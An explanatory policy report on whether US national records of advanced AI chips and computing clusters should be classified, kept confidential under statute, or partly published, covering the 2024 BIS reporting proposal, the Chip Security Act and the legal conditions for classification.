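# Should national compute records be classified? Protection from espionage and the costs of secrecy

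## What national compute records contain and how they are protected now

A national compute record is a government register of advanced AI chips, or of the large clusters that companies build from them. It lists who holds them, where they are and how much computing power ("compute") they provide. Developers train the most capable AI models on many thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months. The chips are expensive and few companies make them, so a government that knows where they are also knows roughly who can build such models.

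A foreign intelligence service would find the same list useful, so governments have to decide how closely to guard it. They could classify it as a national security secret that only officially vetted people may read. They could keep it confidential under an ordinary statute, much as tax offices do with tax returns. Or they could publish some of it. The choice affects how safe the data are from spies, whether legislators and the public can check what officials do with the data, whether companies report willingly, and whether allied governments can use the record. The United States is the most concrete case because its officials and legislators have drafted legal text on compute records.

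The most immediate use of these records is export enforcement. The United States requires licences for many exports of advanced AI chips, and officials worry that buyers in third countries pass chips on to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia. Megaspeed faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, its export blacklist. An inspector with a current list of which chips should be in each building could check it against the chips installed there.

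Governments also want to know which domestic companies could train a large model and whether they guard their models well. A more speculative use is checking international agreements. If states ever agreed to limit AI training, each would need some way to verify the others' chip holdings, and Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that records of chip locations could be very useful for that. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience and makes the point in passing in a short post, but such a use would mean that foreign inspectors might eventually read compute records.

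### The 2024 proposal for reports on models and clusters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on AI chips, published the more detailed of the two US designs in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024), on 11 September 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had directed Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security. The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

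BIS proposed requiring a company to notify it in two cases. The first was if the company carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. The second was if it acquired, built or came into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and BIS counted a combined multiply-and-add as two. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, working at its theoretical maximum, would complete a run exactly at the first in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, which is between eleven and twelve days. Real clusters work well below their maximum, so in practice the run would take some weeks. A cluster at the threshold would have something like 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard part for AI training when BIS wrote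 the rule.

Each quarter, on 15 January, April, July and October, a company above either threshold would have sent BIS a short notice listing the relevant activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. After filing, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. The requirement would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to companies and other bodies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres would have counted as companies.

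The answers would have held much more than a list of machines. BIS named four topics that its questions had to address:

- training activities, current and planned, with the physical and cyber protections around them
- who owns and possesses the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how the company guards them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or do something dangerous
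- anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security

The list does not include cluster locations, although the executive order required them and BIS reserved the right to ask about other topics. Under this design, the compute record would have been part of a file that also described how companies defend their most valuable models. That description arguably deserves stronger protection than a data centre's address.

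BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. Yet the proposed rule had companies email their quarterly notices to a departmental address and did not mention encryption. Companies would have sent detailed answers later, in a form BIS had yet to prescribe, so the most sensitive material might not have been sent by email. But even the notice alone would have revealed, up to six months ahead, that a named company was going to start a very large training run or take over a very large cluster.

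BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology companies, would have exceeded the thresholds and had to file. It expected the number to rise as the technology spread, unless it raised the thresholds. It is odd that the range starts at zero, since BIS had surveyed the same industry eight months earlier. Perhaps a narrower range would have revealed survey answers. BIS estimated that filing would take all new filers a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

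To protect the information, BIS relied on section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which already governed its industry surveys. The Act lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether US industry can support the national defence. Section 705(d) covers information that the President deems confidential or that the company supplying it asks to have treated as confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. Anyone who wilfully violates this prohibition faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. BIS promised to treat everything filed under the new rule as confidential, so companies would not have had to ask.

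BIS had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports, but BIS kept its power to collect them under the Defense Production Act, which it held through an older order, Executive Order 13603 of 2012. As long as Congress keeps the Act's information powers in force, a later administration could start collecting again with a survey, without new legislation. BIS sent a mandatory survey of this kind on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, to gather the information that Executive Order 14110 called for. Its files therefore presumably hold a partial compute record from 2024, under the confidentiality rule of section 705(d).

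### The Chip Security Act

The other US design starts from chips that leave the country. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. Its main purpose is to stop smuggling, and its main tool is a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad. The term is broad. An exporter might satisfy it with periodic audits at the customer's site, with attestations from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or with a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server. (The delay in the reply puts an upper limit on how far from the server the chip can be.)

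Huizenga's version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is a proposed addition to the annual defence bill that includes the record as an enforcement power. The Secretary of Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips that includes the location and current end-user of each, meaning the organisation that runs the chip. Commerce may also verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and may require anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, guarding, distribution or export of covered chips to provide the information the record needs. No provision requires Commerce to keep the record. Rehman, who read the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, found the same optional wording and thought it a mistake.

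The scheme effectively excludes chips inside the United States. Huizenga's text provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to those chips, though it does not explicitly forbid the Secretary from doing so. But Commerce could demand information only about chips on their way to a foreign country or already in one, so it would have little to put in a domestic record.

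The two designs would therefore collect different records, though they overlap where a US company runs a cluster through a foreign branch. The 2024 BIS design covers a handful of very large clusters and the companies behind them. The Chip Security Act would give Commerce information about individual chips abroad, in far greater numbers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped. Neither design would produce a full national register. A government that wanted one would have to combine them and add the domestic clusters below the 2024 threshold.

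The Act uses an existing confidentiality clause, section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises US export controls on commercial goods. The clause covers information that companies submit, or that Commerce obtains, in connection with licence applications, reporting and record-keeping duties, enforcement and other operations under the 2018 statute. Commerce must withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary determines that release is in the national interest. A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, does not override the clause.

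Section 1761(h) gives Commerce no authority to withhold information from Congress, and a committee with jurisdiction can obtain the data if its chair or senior minority member asks. The committee may not disclose what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act has no comparable provision for Congress. Licensing data also fall under the export clause, and a committee chair has made some of them public. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that included the approval figures for Chinese buyers and also listed 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

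Huizenga's text mentions classification in its rules for Commerce's reports to Congress. Commerce must report on which security mechanisms it recommends, and later on possible improvements to them. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The drafters plainly had classification in mind as an option, yet they chose the export statute's confidentiality clause for the record itself. This is some evidence that they wanted the record kept confidential rather than classified. A President could still try to classify it later, since the power to classify comes from an executive order and needs no permission in the bill.

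The scheme would be cheap for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the March committee version, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those staff would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Companies that need no export licence but help to make, sell or transfer the chips would have to supply information on request. The office expected them to have that information readily available, and expected the cost to be below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate on business as a large one. The estimate includes nothing for security clearances or classified computer systems, so it applies only to an unclassified record.

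The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Huizenga offered his version for the defence bill at the end of June, and the House passed that bill in July, according to the Speaker's announcement, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Senate and House then had to agree on a common text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. Both chambers still had to vote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

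It was still unclear at that point whether the final text keeps the record and confidentiality clauses, because the negotiators had not released it. Eastland's anonymous sources said that the Act had undergone "minimal changes", but her summary covers the duty to track or inventory exported chips and does not mention the record. The drafting history is mildly encouraging for the record clause, which was optional in March and remained so in June. A neighbouring provision grew weaker over the same period. The committee version obliged Commerce to make companies report when a security mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, while the June version only permits Commerce to do so. The record clause probably survives in its optional form, since opponents have little reason to fight a power that Commerce may ignore.

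Some of the data will exist whether or not Commerce keeps a record. In the week of the Senate deal, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing power, to adopt software called Fleet Intelligence. The software can track where processors are so that US government auditors can check. A government record built on such software would be a second copy of data that private companies already hold.

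### Grades of protection, from public to Top Secret

US practice offers six grades for a record like this. The table sets out the rules for each.

| Grade | Who may see the data | On what systems | What follows disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Any, including the open web | Nothing |
| Statutory confidentiality | Officials who need the data for their work, and others whom the statute admits, such as a congressional committee under section 1761(h) | Ordinary unclassified government systems; the two statutes name none | Up to a year in prison or a fine, and for federal employees dismissal |
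| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Anyone with a lawful government purpose; no clearance | Unclassified systems that meet a set security baseline | Discipline by the agency; prosecution only where another law provides for it |
| Confidential | People with a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know | Networks and safes approved for classified material | Loss of clearance and job; possible prosecution, with ten years or more in prison |
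| Secret | The same conditions, with a clearance at Secret level | Separate networks for Secret material, such as the Defense Department's SIPRNet | As for Confidential |
| Top Secret | The same conditions, after a deeper background investigation | A further set of separate networks, such as JWICS, and more heavily guarded rooms | As for Confidential |

Statutory confidentiality forbids officials to disclose what companies have told them. The duty comes from section 705(d), section 1761(h) or a similar clause in the law that authorised the collection. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal statute, a federal employee who discloses business secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. Neither section sets its own security standard for the computers that hold the records, though general federal rules on information security apply to them.

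CUI fills part of that gap. It is the government's label for information that is not classified but that officials must handle and share under set rules. An agency can use the label only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy already calls for protection. CUI adds a common marking and a minimum standard for the systems that hold the data, including those of contractors who hold it on the government's behalf. A compute record under either confidentiality clause would seem to qualify, so CUI would be a way of carrying out statutory confidentiality rather than an alternative to it. Neither BIS in 2024 nor Huizenga in 2026 mentioned it. The label binds only those who hold information for the government or received it from the government, so a company's own list of its chips, on its own servers, is not CUI.

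Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines the three classified grades by the harm that officials expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The main practical difference, however, is between CUI and Confidential. An analyst at BIS can open a CUI file at an ordinary desk and email it to a colleague in another department who has a reason to see it. If the file were Confidential, both would need clearances, which can take months to obtain, and access to a network kept apart from the internet. A company that wanted to hold classified parts of the record would need a clearance for its premises as well as for its staff.

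Penalties also rise sharply at that line, but they do not increase with the level of classification. No single US statute punishes every disclosure of classified information. Prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917, which refers to information "relating to the national defense" and carries up to ten years in prison for each offence, and up to life or death for delivering such information to a foreign government. A separate statute carries up to five years in prison for officials and contractors who take classified documents home. None of these penalties depends on whether the document was Confidential or Top Secret. Moving a compute record from Secret to Top Secret would therefore change who may read it and where, but leave the possible sentence much the same.

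Both US designs rely on statutory confidentiality. BIS chose it for data that it called extremely sensitive, and the Chip Security Act uses it for a record that could show where every advanced AI chip sold abroad has gone. In each case the confidentiality clause already existed and the agency's staff knew how to work under it, so the choice may owe as much to convenience as to any judgement about spies. The clause exposes an official who leaks the record to punishment, but protection against an intruder who copies it from a mail server depends more on the security of the system than on the wording of the clause. That gap matters a good deal to the argument for classification. On system security, the 2024 proposal gave only an email address and asked for suggestions.

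## Three views: classify, keep confidential by statute, or publish

Few writers on government registers of AI want to publish everything in them. The dispute is over how much to withhold, and whether a law that bars officials from telling journalists also adequately protects the information from foreign intelligence services. A proposal about AI models, rather than chips, covers most of the considerations.

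McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that each national government keep a database of the most capable models, and that developers file an entry before releasing one. The entry would give the computing power used in training and general information about the hardware, and describe the security around the model. It would overlap a good deal with the file BIS wanted to build.

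McKernon and colleagues looked at registers in other industries to decide who should read this database. Public registers give the most accountability. Americans, for example, can look up whether regulators have approved a medicine and whether a cheaper equivalent exists. Other registers are partly closed to protect trade secrets. The European Union publishes the classification and labelling of registered chemicals but keeps their full composition confidential. A few registers are mostly closed because their contents are dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a database of the quantities and locations of nuclear material worldwide, and it restricts most of the data to authorised staff and member states because a thief or saboteur could use the information.

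McKernon and colleagues expected an AI registry to hold both commercial secrets and dangerous information. They counted the location of data centres and the identities of people with access to a model as dangerous, because these "could be targets for sabotage, harm, or theft". They also worried that details of a model's size and training would spur rivals to race, and that criminals would learn from test results what a model could do for them.

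They recommended that the registry start out confidential, with access only for approved people in government. The one exception was a search page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a particular model. They wanted to fine businesses that use unregistered models, and a business could not comply without a way to check. Some of their reasons for confidentiality were practical. A closed registry would be quicker to set up, meet less resistance from AI companies and face less public scrutiny. An advocate of publication would consider the reduced scrutiny a drawback.

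McKernon and colleagues' proposal is close to statutory confidentiality. They wanted protection against physical and electronic attack, but they suggested ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard that ordinary companies use, as the model. Their nuclear example, the IAEA, supports more secrecy than that, but not quite national classification. The IAEA's member states include rivals of the United States, whereas a US record marked Secret would be closed to every foreign government until an American official decided to share it.

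### The case for classification

Few people, if any, argue in public for classifying a whole compute record. Anyone making the best case for it has to draw on people who accept one or two of its premises but mostly want something else.

One premise is that a complete record is a target list. A saboteur could find a single address in a local newspaper, but a full list would let them rank the sites and pick out the ones that a company could not replace. The more detailed the list, the greater the danger. In its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, asked BIS to register every large cluster in the United States down to the individual processors. Data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and chip makers would report large purchases.

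The Institute also suggested that a threshold of 10^19 operations per second might be better than 10^20. A cluster at the lower threshold would need about 116 days for a reportable training run, ten times as long as one at the higher threshold, and the change would add many smaller sites to the registry. The Institute did not say how secret the registry should be. But a saboteur who obtained such a registry, along with the descriptions of physical and electronic defences that BIS planned to collect, would know where the sites were and how they were protected.

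The record would also measure national capacity. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington research group, said in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that the reports would help the government understand US industrial capabilities in AI and their potential vulnerabilities. The Center took no position on secrecy, but a foreign government would learn the same things from the same reports. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it wanted to know how many US companies could build very capable models, whether the government needed to stimulate their development, and which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. Although no single company's filing would reveal it, an adversary with the full set might see where US supply was short and which models were poorly guarded.

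Another argument is that nobody can undo a leak, even if a court punishes the official responsible. Companies can change their passwords afterwards, but they can hardly move a data centre that has its own power supply. This argument is convincing for locations but less so for chip counts. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that leading chips stay in the largest clusters for a surprisingly short time, and that their owners will probably resell them when the next generation arrives. A stolen chip inventory would therefore go out of date, perhaps within a few years, while a map of sites would remain useful for much longer.

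The most important premise in the case for classification is that only classified systems and vetted staff can withstand a hostile state. The Institute for Progress (2025), an innovation policy think tank, comes closest to making this claim. It warned that advanced AI models "can easily be stolen and used against us by our adversaries", and that saboteurs could easily damage the computing infrastructure. It blamed a market failure in which a company that spent enough on security to keep out the best Chinese state-backed hackers would risk falling behind its competitors. A government office that handles sensitive filings on an ordinary network faces the same hackers and also has other uses for its money.

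The Institute for Progress proposed to protect data centres rather than government files, and to do so without classification. In its "Special Compute Zones", companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts in return for strong security. The standards it named for the most advanced sites include NIST SP 800-171, FedRAMP High and the third level of the Defense Department's CMMC scheme, all of which are for unclassified information. The Institute conceded that these standards were incomplete against the most sophisticated attackers, which supports the case for classification. But it wanted to fill the gap with direct government help in security design, staff screening, monitoring and test attacks, which an agency could also use to protect an unclassified record.

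In its proposals for permits, the Institute did list the exemption for classified information then in the federal rules as one way to speed up environmental review of these sites. Such an exemption can keep parts of a review from the public, so it might deprive outsiders of one source of information about data centres.

People who expect a secret national AI project go further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running the development of the most advanced AI, with cleared staff in secure facilities. He worried mainly about the theft of model weights and research secrets, rather than of a register of chips. But anyone who shares his view would presumably want to classify the list of clusters, because it would describe the project's facilities. The US government hid the purpose of the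 factories that made material for the atomic bomb during the Second World War for much the same reason.

Classification might also be cheap if few people needed the record. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to require about ten extra staff, and clearing them would cost very little compared with losing the list. But ten people could not do much with the record on their own.

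### The case for statutory confidentiality

The clearest support for this view came from the companies that would have to file reports, through three trade bodies that responded to BIS on 11 October 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked BIS to make the reports confidential, store them securely and exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) welcomed BIS's promise of confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act but asked that the rule name the FOIA exemption explicitly. The Software & Information Industry Association (2024), which has nearly 400 member companies, asked BIS to clarify whether the exemption would apply. Records under the Chip Security Act would already be exempt through the export-control clause behind it, which would give the trade bodies most of the legal protection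 they requested.

SIIA and CCIA saw storage as the weak point. SIIA objected to filing by email, partly because companies often encrypt an attachment and then send the password in a separate message, so an intruder who gets into the mailbox has both. It suggested a dedicated portal like the one where software suppliers file security statements with the US cybersecurity agency. However companies filed, SIIA wanted BIS to hold the data in "an isolated environment with careful access controls" and to make it difficult to copy anything out, citing recent breaches of government-held information. CCIA asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule, arguing that this would build trust between the agency and companies.

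SIIA's isolated environment resembles a classified network in several technical respects. If BIS built it well, classification would mainly add vetting of readers, approved rooms and networks, and heavier penalties for leaks. Those additions may be worth having, particularly against a spy on the staff. But the mail server in the 2024 proposal would no longer be a fair example of unclassified storage, since both options would be guarded systems.

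Both SIIA and CCIA also recommended that BIS collect less. SIIA wanted companies to report only records narrowly tailored to national defence, since nobody can steal data from the government that it never collected. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, asked for data on individual processors and the raw data from tests that try to make models misbehave. A short register of cluster sizes may need only modest protection, but the argument for classifying the file, or at least splitting it, gets stronger as the file grows.

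The argument for statutory confidentiality is that many people without clearances need the data. Export inspectors need it on site, and companies have to discuss their entries with officials. The Chamber listed the company teams that would have to contribute: those that run the computing infrastructure, build models, test them, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. If BIS classified its questions or its combined picture of the industry, companies could still use their own unclassified data, but BIS could discuss the classified material only with people who held clearances.

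Other agencies would need access too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommends that BIS share information critical to safety and security with other bodies, under clear criteria for who receives what. Officials could tag reports on an issue to go to particular recipients for a set period. More ambitiously, BIS could act as a clearing house that sorts incoming reports and passes them on. Classified systems also have distribution lists, but an outside laboratory that tests models, or a public health agency, might lack the clearances and network needed to receive the reports.

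Some reports would also be urgent. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to disclose unforeseen model behaviour within a week of discovering it, and IAPS wanted BIS to be able to request reports between the quarterly dates. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also suggested extra reports on significant unanticipated developments. These requests concern models more than chips, but BIS planned to collect information on both in one process. If it classified the whole file, handling rules suited to a list of sites might delay a warning about a model.

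The trade bodies have a stake in the outcome, since their members want to keep information from competitors and journalists and would rather not pay for clearances and secure rooms. None of the three asked for classification, but that is weak evidence that they considered and rejected it, because BIS had asked only how to collect and store the data. Their detailed advice on storage is more useful because it shows that an agency could close much of the gap in the 2024 proposal without a secrecy order.

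### The case for publication

The case for publishing much of the record rests on how governments would use it. BIS said the reports would help it decide whether to support development of specific types of model. Export officials would use a record of chips abroad to choose whom to inspect and perhaps whom to blacklist. These decisions can be worth billions of dollars to a few large companies, and those companies would supply most of the evidence. If the record is not published, competitors, journalists and voters have little way to tell whether officials read it correctly or favoured someone.

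Another argument for openness is that it could help catch errors. The Future of Life Institute proposed several safeguards against a company intentionally misleading BIS. Employees would have a confidential channel to the agency, and BIS would compare AI developers' reports with those of chip makers and data centres, and later with location signals from the chips themselves. The government would run all of these checks, but an advocate of publication can accept them and argue for letting the public check the records too. Residents know whether a building is in use, and analysts who follow the industry might notice a total that cannot be right.

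Officials already rely on outside researchers. When BIS needed to show during rule-making that its training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", it cited a public list by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models. BIS could not easily have used its own confidential survey answers for this purpose.

Advocates of publication can also argue that secrecy protects less than it seems to, because large clusters are hard to hide. The Institute for Progress described clusters of several gigawatts, each needing as much energy as multiple nuclear power plants. Even smaller sites need power lines, cooling equipment and permits. Anyone who knows a site's power supply can estimate its computing capacity. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 100,000 of them, roughly the 2024 reporting threshold, would need about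 140 megawatts. The estimate depends on the chip generation, but it would be close enough for many purposes, including those of a foreign planner.

The strength of this argument depends on the record. It works for large domestic clusters, but outsiders can see the building more easily than they can identify the tenant. As the Future of Life Institute noted, companies often train models on chips that someone else owns. Satellites also can't show how well a company guards its model weights. Individual chips are even harder to track. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry. A register of exported chips would therefore contain much that the public could not find out for itself.

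An adversary may already know some of what compute records contain. The Chinese government can ask Chinese companies which chips they hold, so hiding lawful sales to China keeps little from it. It might not know how much US officials have discovered about smuggled chips. Publishing that would warn smugglers which routes to abandon, and few people who want more openness would ask for it.

A full public register of chips, site by site, has no obvious advocate either. Among those who responded to BIS, IAPS comes closest. It wanted a larger role for independent testers, civil society groups and other public bodies, and it wanted companies' employees and third parties to be able to submit their own reports. But it proposed sharing information with specific recipients rather than publishing it. Environmental groups and residents near data centres do ask operators to disclose their electricity and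 water use, for reasons unrelated to AI policy. As the arithmetic above shows, the electricity figure would also reveal much of a site's computing capacity.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also write of transparency, but their purpose is to let governments halt dangerous training runs worldwide. They propose a global register to which chip makers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors from an international body or national regulators would check the entries against factory logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies. They name policymakers, regulators and inspectors as the readers of this data. The scheme could work without publication, but it would hardly work if each country withheld its part of the data from foreign inspectors.

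### Where the views part

Hardly anyone would publish a description of a company's defences, and most of those who want more secrecy would accept that the existence of a large data centre is no secret. The remaining disagreements turn largely on matters of fact:

- Can US officials classify information that private companies collected about their own property? If they can classify only the combined list, companies remain free to reveal their own entries.
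- How often have foreign services stolen data from classified systems, and how often from well-guarded unclassified ones? Classification is worth its cost only if the difference is large, and if a spy could not get much the same data from the companies or their suppliers.
- How much would the complete record add to what a patient outsider can work out from permits, power supplies and satellite pictures? The answer may differ between large clusters at home and single chips abroad.
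- Would anyone outside the agency notice if officials misread the record or used it to favour a company? Confidentiality laws and classification may leave legislators with quite different powers to find out.
- Would companies report more fully to a classified system because they trusted it, or less fully because it was costly and they could not see what became of their data?
- Could a customs officer in an allied country get a classified entry in time to stop a shipment?

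## Whether the law allows compute records to be classified

US officials could probably classify a compiled register of large computing clusters, and perhaps the most sensitive parts of each company's report. But they could not use that power to stop a company from talking about its own chips. These limits come from an executive order rather than a statute, so a President could change them without Congress.

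Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), set four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must concern one of eight listed subjects, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

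The order was still in force in early December 2026, though a replacement could come at any time. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system at the National Archives, issued new procedures for appeals under the order on 17 August. Its director, Michael Thomas, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the current rules. According to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, every President since Truman has either issued his own order or adopted an earlier one.

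### Who may classify, and at what level

According to the Department of Commerce's *Information Security and Classification Management*, only three people at the department can classify new information, and only up to Secret: the Secretary, the Director for Security, and the Deputy Under Secretary for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The limit comes from a presidential order, the Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010), which gives Top Secret authority to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and 17 other officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce. A Top Secret compute register would therefore need a decision from outside the department. BIS might want to avoid that, since another agency would then have a say in who could read the register.

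Three officials can still cause a great many documents to be classified. Once one of them has decided that a kind of information is Secret, any trained employee who copies or summarises it must carry the marking over, which is called derivative classification. Lauren Harper reports in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the government made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which government-wide figures exist. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. If the Deputy Under Secretary classified the combined cluster figures, every map, briefing and email that repeated them would have to carry the same marking.

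### Whose information it is

The ownership condition is the most awkward to apply to compute records, because companies own the chips and usually know the facts about them first. Suppose an invented company, Larkmoor, has a cluster of 120,000 H100 chips in Ohio and must report it to BIS. The filing gives the cluster's address and theoretical maximum speed, about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, and describes its guards and network defences. Larkmoor keeps its own inventory, while BIS keeps the filing and copies the main figures into a register with those of other companies.

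The order does not cover the inventory, which Larkmoor made for its own purposes and which no official controls. It clearly covers the register, because BIS produces it. Whether it covers the filing is less clear. BIS could argue that Larkmoor produced the filing for the government, since it exists only because BIS asked questions. Larkmoor could reply that producing information for the government means doing the government's work as a contractor, and that BIS's reading would also cover every tax return.

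BIS could also argue that it controls the filing because it decides who can open its copy. Obama's order doesn't define "control". An earlier order defined it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, which fits a document that officials wrote better than one that a company sent in. BIS probably still has the stronger case. Under its reading, the other three conditions would still prevent nearly all tax returns from being classified, and judges tend to defer to the executive on secrecy.

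But winning that argument would let BIS classify only the filing. Larkmoor would still own the information it had before it filed, and could give a newspaper the same address and chip count the next day. It would have to keep secret only the classified information BIS gave it in return, such as a warning of a planned attack.

This problem does not arise when the government generates the information. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Government agencies would run that process, so they could classify the results. By contrast, nearly all the information in a compute record comes from a company.

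### Subject, damage and doubt

A compute record easily meets the subject condition. The eight subjects include scientific, technological and economic matters related to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of installations and infrastructure. They also include foreign relations and confidential sources, which would cover a record of chips abroad if some entries came from informants in the smuggling trade.

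Damage to national security is harder to show. The order defines national security as national defence and foreign relations, so harm to Larkmoor's business does not count by itself. The description of guards and network defences would probably meet the test because it would help an attacker, at least if the government relies on Larkmoor's models or fears their theft. The address is a weak candidate because the county and people who drive past already know it. The chip count falls between the two, since an outsider could estimate it from the site's power supply.

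Under Obama's executive order, officials may not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, and if they doubt the level, they must choose the lower one. An official who followed this rule carefully would leave the address unclassified, and probably the chip count too. The defences could go in a classified annex, which the order recommends when only a small part of a document needs protection. But nobody can enforce this rule in court, because Obama wrote that it creates no rights that a judge may review.

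An official also does not have to write down the expected damage. The marking only has to give a concise reason and cite one of the listed subjects. Harper considers the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and wants Congress to order a stricter definition, building on a bipartisan bill introduced in 2024. A stricter definition would matter a good deal for compute records, because the harm from disclosing them is often indirect.

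The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. Someone in charge of a compute record could be tempted to do any of these. The register might show that BIS had overlooked a smuggling route, for example, and Larkmoor would like to keep its capacity hidden from rivals. But the ban applies to the motive, so embarrassing information can stay secret if an official also has a genuine security reason, and outsiders can rarely prove which reason came first.

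Classification would add to the existing confidentiality clauses. For example, under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, Commerce may share export licensing and enforcement information case by case with departments that have no enforcement role. If Commerce classified an entry, it could still share it this way, but only with people who have clearances.

### When unclassified facts make a secret list

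The compilation rule gives BIS its best legal argument for classifying the register. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and if that association or relationship meets the ordinary conditions for classification.

Suppose the register lists twelve clusters with a combined maximum of 2 × 10^21 operations per second, and four of them, which account for 1.3 × 10^21, get their electricity through the same substation. No single filing reveals that about two-thirds of the listed capacity depends on one piece of equipment. An official could easily describe the damage if a saboteur found out. The case for classifying a bare list of twelve addresses is weaker, because the only connection it shows between the sites is that they are on the same list. BIS might argue that a complete list also reveals that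 there is no thirteenth site, but it is doubtful whether that counts as a relationship.

Courts have accepted this kind of argument. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, the Army had classified a compilation of ratings for all its major combat units, although each rating was unclassified on its own. The trial court held that the Army could not classify the compilation and ordered almost immediate disclosure, according to a summary by the Department of Justice. The federal appeals court in Washington put the order on hold and in 1982 upheld the classification. A table of combat units and their ratings resembles a table of clusters and their capacities. But the Army produced the ratings itself, and there were no private owners who could lawfully publish them one by one.

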